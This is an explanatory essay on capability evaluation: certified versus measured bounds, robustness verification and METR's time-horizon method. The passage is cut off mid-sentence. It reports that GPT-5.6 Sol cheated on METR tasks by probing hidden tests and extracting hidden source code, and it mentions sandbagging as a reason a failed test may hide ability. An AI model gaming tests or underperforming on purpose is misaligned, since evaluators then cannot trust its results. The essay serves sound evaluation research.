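# Measured and certified bounds on what AI systems can do, and how to report them

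## What a measured estimate and a certified bound each claim

A measured estimate describes how an AI system performed on the trials an evaluator ran, such as 87% of test questions answered correctly. A certified bound covers a whole stated set of conditions, including untested ones, and gives a value that the true quantity will not fall below (a lower bound) or exceed (an upper bound). It rests on a list of assumptions and either a proof or a statistical procedure with a stated confidence. A two-tier report gives both the estimate and a more conservative guaranteed value for the same quantity.

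Which bound a person needs depends on what they are worried about. Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to repair security flaws in its pharmacy software, and asks how often the repairs are correct. The hospital needs a guaranteed minimum. If it knows that at least 95% of repairs are correct, it can plan how much checking its staff must do, and a true rate of 98% would do no harm. A regulator looking at the same model may worry that it could break into a hospital network, since finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. The regulator needs a guaranteed maximum, because a minimum doesn't rule out the model being more capable.

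A valid bound can still be useless. For example, the claim that the repairs are correct between 0% and 100% of the time is always true but gives no information about how often they are correct. A valid bound's looseness is its distance from the true value. If a model is right 98% of the time, a guaranteed minimum of 80% is loose by 18 percentage points.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

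The regulator is asking about a capability, which is what a system can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a propensity as what a system tends to do. Suppose the company has trained its model to refuse requests for help with attacks, and the model refuses all of a thousand such requests. That result measures a propensity. The model may still be able to help anyone who finds a way around the refusals.

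Ordinary test scores mix capability and propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduced benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving answers beyond what one knows). Systems with similar capability profiles but different propensities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is successfully manifesting it. Tests record performance, so the evaluator has to infer competence. Inferring competence from a success is much safer than inferring its absence from a failure.

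### Why a success proves more than a failure

If the regulator's evaluators build a copy of the hospital network and the model breaks into it, they have shown that it can. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a model can do it, and that security measures must guard against at least that level of capability.

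If the model fails, it might still have succeeded if the evaluators had chosen different instructions, tools or computing budget. These choices, and any further training used to bring out what a model can do, are called elicitation. A capable model can fail because of poor elicitation, or because of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

The asymmetry comes from the logic of the word "can". "The model can do it" means that at least one way of using the model works, so one example is enough. "The model cannot do it" means that every way fails, and a list of failed attempts doesn't cover every way. To put this in symbols, let $s(e)$ be the model's success rate under elicitation $e$, and let $E$ be the set of all elicitations that matter. The regulator wants to know

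$$C = \max_{e \in E} s(e).$$

Evaluators who have tried $e_1, \dots, e_n$ know at best that $C$ is at least the largest of $s(e_1), \dots, s(e_n)$. Further tests may raise this lower bound but can't establish an upper bound.

Someone also has to decide what belongs in $E$. Barnett and Thiergart note that for misuse by people, only the capabilities people can elicit matter. A misaligned system acting autonomously might use abilities that no human evaluator had discovered, which would make $E$ larger and much harder to describe.

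Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it "a commonplace" that tests give only a lower bound on capability, and traces part of the problem to the evaluator. A model that can distinguish everything its evaluator can, and more, can answer as if it could distinguish only what the evaluator can. Passing a test therefore sets a lower bound on what the model can distinguish, never an upper one. Pressing the model harder doesn't change that, and only an evaluator that can make finer distinctions can raise the lower bound.

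Successes also need careful interpretation, because they prove only the ability that the test required. In one test that Mahran analyses, the model must send back a reply that the evaluator cannot tell from the original message. A program that copies its input will pass every time, so a perfect score is no evidence of competence. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that gets 60% on a standardised set of cybersecurity questions will probably get about 60% on more questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set.

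### For robustness the directions reverse

Robustness is a system's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody tampers with the input. The standard example is an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to a class such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker tries to change the answer by altering the pixels slightly, within a fixed limit. Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under *every* alteration within the limit.

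Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the system classifies it correctly under every permitted alteration. Each image that an attack breaks therefore lowers the upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A failed attack doesn't show that the image is safe, since a better attack might succeed. Raising the lower bound requires a proof, for a particular image, that no permitted alteration changes the answer.

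*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) describes such a proof in terms of a margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for a wrong one. The smallest value this margin takes over all permitted alterations is $f^\star$. Finding $f^\star$ exactly usually takes too much computation, so a verifier (the program that searches for the proof) computes a number guaranteed not to exceed it. If that number is positive for every wrong class, the image is safe. If it is negative, $f^\star$ might still be positive, so the result is "unknown".

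So every image ends up broken, proven safe or undecided. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for CNN-A-Adv, a small network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The network classified 70.5% of the unaltered test images correctly. Attacks reduced that to 63.5%, and the best verifier proved 49% safe. Out of every 100 images, the network got 29.5 wrong without any alteration, attacks broke another 7, proofs covered 49, and 14.5 remained undecided. The true worst-case accuracy on these images is between 49% and 63.5%.

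That gap is partly due to the verifier. Chiu and colleagues also ran earlier methods on the same network, and these proved between 0% and 13.5% of the images safe. The newer method proved more only because its mathematics was better. On another network, trained on handwritten digits, the attack figure and the proved figure were both 84.5%, so the result is exact for those images and that limit.

A low certified figure is therefore not evidence of weakness. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of methods for training networks that are easier to verify, includes an extreme case in which a digit classifier kept 98.95% accuracy under attack but had a certified accuracy of almost 0%. Another, trained by a different method, scored 98.58% under attack and 98.52% certified. The first classifier's near-zero figure is a valid lower bound, but a buyer can learn almost nothing from it. The second classifier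 is 0.37 percentage points less accurate under attack but has a much stronger guarantee, which seems to me a good trade in any setting where attackers are likely.

The words "lower" and "upper" also swap when an author reports error instead of accuracy, though the underlying facts are the same. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) describes certified methods as giving upper bounds on a network's error and attacks as giving lower bounds, which may be far below the true error.

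| Quantity | What successful cases give | What needs a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability, over all ways of using the model | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| Worst-case accuracy, over all permitted alterations | Upper bound, from successful attacks | Lower bound |
| Worst-case error, over all permitted alterations | Lower bound, from successful attacks | Upper bound |
| Average success rate on a stated kind of job | An estimate, which may be too high or too low | A bound in either direction |

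The hospital's question, in the last row, differs from the others because it concerns an average. An average can hide failures that are concentrated in one place. If 99% of the model's repairs are correct but the incorrect 1% all involve one type of flaw, an attacker who knows this can target that type every time. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) treats the distinction between average and worst case as separate from the distinction between showing presence and showing absence, and notes that a study can be strong on one and weak on the other.

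Certified accuracy is part bound and part estimate, because it takes the worst case over alterations to each image and then averages over the test images. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) gives a theorem that extends the figure from the test images to the expected accuracy against any attacker who stays within the limit. The theorem assumes, roughly, that the classes are far enough apart that a small alteration can't turn a true example of one class into a true example of another. Accuracy measured against a fixed set of attacks has no such theorem to support it.

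### Four kinds of support for a bound

A **demonstration**, a recorded run of the system, is the simplest support for a claim. It can establish a lower bound on a capability or an upper bound on robustness. The main remaining dispute is whether the recorded task matches the claim.

**Argument** is used when the regulator needs a ceiling but has only failed attempts as evidence. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes inability arguments, which hold that a system could not perform certain harmful tasks even if nobody tried to stop it. Developers had relied mainly on these in their safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe. The evidence is usually capability tests plus assumptions, such as that the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities about as well as any attacker could. The result is an argued upper estimate, a ceiling based on evidence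 and judgement. It may be right, but it has no error rate, and if a key assumption fails, it could be wrong by any amount.

A **statistical guarantee** comes with an error rate. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, from which one might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the record supports that bound with only 63% confidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. At the more common 95% level, the record supports a bound of about three failures per million miles. Even this bound holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers might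 start driving more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. The earlier miles would then be weak evidence of how often the car will fail.

**Proof** covers every case in its specification, the exact statement of the property and the conditions it covers. A method is sound if its bounds are never wrong when its assumptions hold. A procedure with 95% confidence is not sound in this sense, since its bounds may be wrong one time in twenty. Software designed to produce proofs can also be unsound. Zhou and colleagues left one tool's results out of a comparison partly because some were unsound, meaning that the tool had reported an instance as safe when a counterexample existed.

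When a proof is sound, the remaining doubt is about its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps, relative to a mathematical model of its surroundings. If that model has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong at each step, the system will meet the specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1% and 500 steps, this lower bound is about 61%.

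They also rank verification methods from 0 to 10, and consider guarantees strong from level 8 up. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and standardised tests are level 2. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check.

The hospital can describe the repairs it needs, draw a random sample of them and obtain a statistical guarantee. The regulator, however, is worried about whichever method works best for an attacker, and a random sample of methods could easily miss it. A proof would need an exact specification of what counts as breaking in, across every way of using the model. In practice, the regulator can usually demonstrate a lower bound on what the model can do but can only argue for an upper bound.

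### Certificates and certification

The word "certified" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In mathematics and computer science, a certificate is an object that lets somebody else check a claim, such as a written-out proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that finding a proof can be very hard, while checking one takes only a few hundred lines of code. The certificate covers only its specification. A proof about one photograph and a small change to its pixels does not establish how the classifier performs in fog or with a cracked lens, or whether anyone should put it in a car.

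Certification of an aircraft or a medical device is an authority's decision that the product meets the requirements for its use. According to Navaie, it requires showing that specific failures will not occur at unacceptable rates across operating conditions, and commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Approval does not prove that an aircraft will never crash. Navaie's own proposal, a code of practice for AI safety research, aims for auditability rather than certification, meaning that outsiders can inspect and contest the evidence for a claim. In "certified bound" and "certified accuracy", "certified" refers to the proof or the statistical procedure and does not imply that an authority has approved anything.

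## How a capability is measured and its uncertainty stated

Suppose the hospital's evaluators give the model 200 security flaws to repair, and it repairs 174 correctly, a score of 87%. A different 200 flaws would probably have produced a slightly different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a score $p$ on $n$ unrelated questions it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

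which comes to 2.4 percentage points here. Scores land within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the evaluators can report 87% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 92%.

That interval assumes that the 200 flaws are a random sample of the flaws the hospital will face, and that they are unrelated to each other. Test questions are often related. If the flaws came from 20 programs, ten from each, a model that repaired one flaw would probably repair others in the same program, because they resemble each other. If the results for two flaws in the same program have a correlation of $r$, and each program supplies $m$ flaws, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)r$. With ten flaws per program and a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to roughly 78% to 96%, about twice as wide as an interval that ignores the clustering.

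Small samples cause a different problem. If the model repairs 20 flaws out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, but 20 successes don't show that the model never fails. An exact binomial bound avoids this mistake.

### From task lengths to a time horizon

A score of 87% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the questions were. METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the task length, in skilled-human time, at which a model has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50%. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a skilled person would need, and the model usually finishes much faster.

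METR first times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) If there are no usable times for a task, a researcher or other expert estimates its length. The tasks that Kwa and colleagues describe range from picking out a certain type of file, which takes three seconds, to speeding up a program for testing financial trades, which takes eight hours. Version 1.1 of the suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks.

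The model then attempts the same tasks, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, compared with about eight in earlier measurements. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks are instead scored on a continuous scale, and for these METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On a group of eight-hour research engineering tasks, for example, the model must match the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on them.

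Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task and $p(t)$ is the predicted success rate. For each model, the fit estimates $h$, the 50% horizon, and $\beta$, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as a single task instead of sixteen times.

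A small example shows how the fit works. Imagine a model that passes 90% of 15-minute tasks, 60% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The odds of success are 9 to 1, then 1.5 to 1, then 0.25 to 1, so they fall by a factor of six each time the length quadruples. A logistic curve fits these numbers exactly, with

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 6}{\ln 4} \approx 1.29.$$

The odds at one hour are 1.5, and they reach 1 (a 50% chance) at $h = 60 \times 1.5^{1/1.29}$, or about 82 minutes. For any other success rate $p$, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives

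$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At 80% this is about 28 minutes. Real data never fit the curve exactly, so METR's program searches for the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and fails most likely.

### Where the error bars come from

METR gets its 95% interval from a bootstrap, which resamples the existing test to imitate drawing a different one. A program draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task, then fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. In METR's January 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

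Most of that width comes from the limited number of tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of the mixed tasks, running every task six times instead of once would shrink the standard error of its average score by 15%, and even unlimited runs would shrink it by only 18%. Doubling the number of tasks would shrink it by 29%.

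The same pattern holds for other models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome. If the runs had been independent, as the standard fit assumes, the figure would have been about 60%. An evaluator who counted six runs of one task as six separate tasks would therefore report an interval that is far too narrow. METR's bootstrap avoids this by drawing whole task families first.

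A hard task tends to be hard for every model, so an unlucky selection of tasks lowers all the measured horizons together. Comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more certain than the individual values, and the long-run trend is more certain still. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. Small differences between models remain hard to interpret, and METR (2026) warns that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

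### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap covers the luck of the draw in tasks and runs. It leaves out every choice that stays the same from one resample to the next. METR's own analyses give a sense of how much some of these matter:

| Source of error | In the interval? | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | Yes | Often a factor of two in either direction |
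| Chance variation between runs | Yes | Small compared with the choice of tasks |
| Errors in the human times | No | Correcting them might lower the best models' values by about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Shape of the fitted curve | No | Reasonable alternatives lower recent values by up to 35% |
| How to score cheating | No | More than twentyfold for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Work unlike the suite | No | 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision |

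METR found one such error in its own program, which penalized steep curves when it should simply have chosen the curve that best matched the data. Every curve came out a little too flat, and for the strongest models a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task. When METR fixed this on 3 March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake, because every resampled fit contained the same penalty. The change is small next to an interval that spans a factor of two each way, but METR had calculated that interval from other sources of uncertainty and had not allowed for a faulty fit.

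The 50% horizon is not a direct measure of ability, because it can fall when a model's results improve, even if the curve is fitted correctly. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by altering the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

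METR tried a range of other curves and found that the results generally stayed inside its intervals. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that in this suite it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Their curve predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's did, and it moved the 50% horizons of some older models outside METR's published 95% intervals. On their curve, raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller gain in capability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

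The human times are another weak point. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates by researchers and experts are within a factor of four. METR relies most on these estimates for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only five.

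*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the horizons, which widened the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than the intended standard, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate.

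A time horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates matched the rates predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a capable newcomer than by someone who knows the project.

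The suite's tasks are also self-contained and a program can mark them, while real work often has unclear goals and involves other people. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that each additional point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. None of the tasks scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter than METR's chart implies. This is a good reason not to apply METR's figure to a job nobody has tested, though it doesn't make the figure wrong for METR's own suite.

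The upper end of the interval is not a ceiling on capability either, because all the resamples use runs from one elicitation method. METR saw a small effect of elicitation when it switched to new testing software. Two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, had scored significantly higher with the old software, apparently because the old setup suited them better.

### At the edge of the suite

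To locate a 50% crossing, an evaluator needs tasks that the model usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails. A suite is saturated when a model passes nearly every task in it. The curve then reaches 50% only beyond the longest tasks, and small changes in the data can move the crossing a long way.

Another imaginary model, tested on the same three task lengths as before, has odds of success of 16 to 1 at 15 minutes (94%), 8 to 1 at one hour (89%) and 4 to 1 at four hours (80%). The odds halve each time the length quadruples, so they reach 1 to 1, the fitted horizon, at 64 hours. If the success rate on the four-hour tasks were 85% instead of 80%, a difference of one pass if there are 20 of them, the fitted horizon would be about 460 hours. Both horizons are extrapolated from tasks of four hours or less.

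METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 came close enough to that limit to affect the measurement. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR excluded the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate fell by 40%, to just over seven hours, almost entirely because of the model's high scores on a few research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks the drop probably shows how much a small number of tasks can move the result.

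The small number of tasks near the crossing was a problem even before models reached the end of the suite. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the earlier version had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range the leading models had reached in 2025. For a model with a 50% success rate, 14 unrelated tasks give a standard error of 13 percentage points. The tasks' topics were also public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

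Longer tasks help narrow the interval. The January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the revision also changed what METR was measuring. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Reports of a horizon should therefore always include the version of the task suite used to measure it.

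METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

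"At least 16 hours" means that the fitted value lies beyond the point where the suite has enough tasks to locate it. It is not a guaranteed minimum, since the interval goes down to 8.5 hours. The upper end of 55 hours is even less reliable, because no task in the suite is much more than half that long. The result supports the conclusion that the model handled most of the tasks METR could give it. The suite would not distinguish between two models that both reach its limit, even if they differed greatly in ability.

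Other tests have the same limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tests what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without first writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, and the S-shaped curve became less suitable for describing its results.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on skills relevant to AI research. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful.

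Such tasks extend the range of the measurement, but they are expensive. Somebody has to spend days or weeks on a task to establish its human time, and Kwa and colleagues note that realistic difficult tasks often need a person to grade them. Evaluators who save money by estimating the times and automating the grading will reduce the error that comes from a limited range of tasks, but they will add error to the human times and the grades.

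### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

The hospital would not hand over repairs to a model that succeeds half the time, so it would want to know how long a repair can be before the success rate drops below 99%. For the first imaginary model, with its 50% horizon of 82 minutes, the formula gives a 99% horizon of a little over two minutes. But the shortest tasks in that example took 15 minutes, so this figure depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

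METR's suite has the same weakness on a larger scale. The curve has only two parameters, so the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, and progress on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. A 99% horizon would be even further from the part of the curve that the data constrain.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A model with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three of them, so the result would depend on those few failures. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

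The tasks would also need to be very short, which makes them harder to time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow much the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons. That may well be right, but the hospital also needs to know how long the horizon is at the success rate it requires.

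### When the result depends on the scoring rule

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested before its 2026 release, caused a different difficulty. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count these runs, and METR reports what each choice would give:

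| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The interval under the standard rule ends at 40 hours, well below the estimates under the other two rules. A reader who saw only the first row could not tell how much the estimate depends on the rule.

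Each rule has a defect. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a bug in the test, which is a real skill but not the one METR set out to measure. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

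The estimates also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected. METR considers none of them a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, and the two larger ones are far beyond the range in which it trusts its suite. To judge whether Sol was dangerous, METR used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That conclusion is an upper estimate based on argument, as was the ceiling METR had earlier projected for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

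## Why failing a test does not show inability

METR had to argue for a ceiling on Sol's abilities because its test results couldn't supply one. Barnett and Thiergart think the same is true of any capability test that relies on watching what a model does. Their argument has three premises:

1. A test result describes how a model performed under particular elicitation.
2. Different elicitation might make the model succeed at a task it had failed.
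3. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation they used was the best possible.

If these are true, a model that fails a test may still be able to do the task.

A model's score can depend heavily on elicitation. On the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are bugs that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and feeds back the results. With this scaffolding, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the bugs on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The original 5% was therefore not an upper limit on what the model could do.

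Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can gain abilities while in use, because models learn skills from the text they are given (in-context learning). A model that can do most steps of an attack on the hospital's network might learn the missing ones during the attack, and evaluators can't easily predict whether it will.

The third premise is the hardest to avoid. Suppose evaluators try twenty setups, and their best score stops rising after the twelfth. The scores would look the same whether the model had reached its limit or the evaluators had run out of good ideas.

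Barnett and Thiergart also make the stronger claim that a failure alone is not strong evidence of inability. Whether they are right depends on how well the evaluators elicit the system's capabilities.

### When a failure is informative

Let $p$ be the probability, before any testing, that the model can break into the hospital's network. Let $q$ be the probability that the evaluators would bring out this ability if the model had it. If they try and fail, the probability that the model has the ability becomes

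$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)}.$$

If the probability $p$ that a model has an ability is 50% before testing, and evaluators would find the ability only half the time when it is present, their failure to find it lowers the probability to 33%. If they would find it 95% of the time, their failure lowers the probability to just under 5%. So a failure can be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, provided the same effort would almost certainly have found the ability in a model that had it.

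Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this reply for misuse by people. Evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at eliciting the model's capabilities, even if they don't find the best possible method. Evaluators may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) for the dangerous task.

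These advantages depend on keeping attackers from getting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, the evaluators lose nearly all of these advantages. Amateurs are fairly easy to outperform, but a government's hackers may not be, and since their abilities are secret, evaluators can't tell how well they must do to outperform them. The evaluators must also have thought of every kind of attack that matters. Barnett and Thiergart thought these conditions could be met in principle, but that it was "extremely likely" that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet them.

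Attackers also have more time than evaluators. Evaluators stop when the developer has to decide whether to release the model, but attackers can keep trying for as long as it is available, using tools built after the tests. A model's failure on a test therefore becomes weaker evidence of inability as elicitation improves.

### How much elicitation changes a score

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mention earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Such effects vary too much between models and tasks for a single figure to be useful.

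Tools and scaffolding can matter far more, as in the rise from 5% to 71%, but that example is extreme. METR saw only a small effect when it changed its testing software. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses published results on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, to illustrate how several weaknesses in a test setup might combine. In its example, worse scaffolding leaves 53% of performance, fewer tools leave 69% and less reasoning leaves 90%. Multiplying these by the paper's other estimates gives about 12% of the best setup's performance.

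The 12% is a calculated figure, not a measurement. All three comparisons also involved a change of model, so part of each loss comes from using a weaker one. Multiplying the figures assumes the losses are independent, but better reasoning can partly make up for worse scaffolding.

The computing budget affects how long a model can reason and how many attempts it can make. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. Extra attempts often help less than this, because a model that has failed a task once tends to fail it again. They still matter to regulators, since an attacker may need only one success.

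OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots scores against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem, instead of giving a single score. A curve that is still rising at the highest effort tested is a clear sign that the model could do better. A flat curve shows only that more effort of the same kind doesn't help. New tools might still raise the score.

Many reported failures also come from models that were not the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor examined academic papers on language models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the model tested and the best public model at the time of testing was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers didn't give the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor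 estimated it. Among the 746 that did, the median gap was 3.52 points, so the 10.45-point figure may overstate the gap.

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Of the full papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. A reader who sees "AI cannot diagnose this disease" may be looking at a result for a small, old model with its reasoning turned off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change.

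### Best-case performance is not an upper bound

Human help can also turn a failure into a success. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, may be able to do a job but get stuck on a login page or a CAPTCHA. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for testing agents on a few long, realistic tasks and letting people step in when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability being tested.

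Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but a person had to intervene once, avoidably, because the agent had forgotten where some login credentials were. The experiment cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was for developing the app, and nearly all the rest was for the agent's repeated checks on whether Apple had finished its review. An automated test with a small budget and no human help might have recorded a failure. One case can't show how much human help usually adds, though, and they warn that a success is weaker evidence of the agent's independence if the evaluators don't record exactly what people did.

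Kapoor and colleagues describe this kind of testing as a way to find the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve. They mean best-case performance, as opposed to average performance. Suppose a model breaks into the copy of the hospital's network on 10% of attempts with ordinary tools, and on 60% with the best tools and a person to get it past the login page. The 60% is the highest rate anyone has seen, but better elicitation might raise it to 80%. In the notation used earlier,

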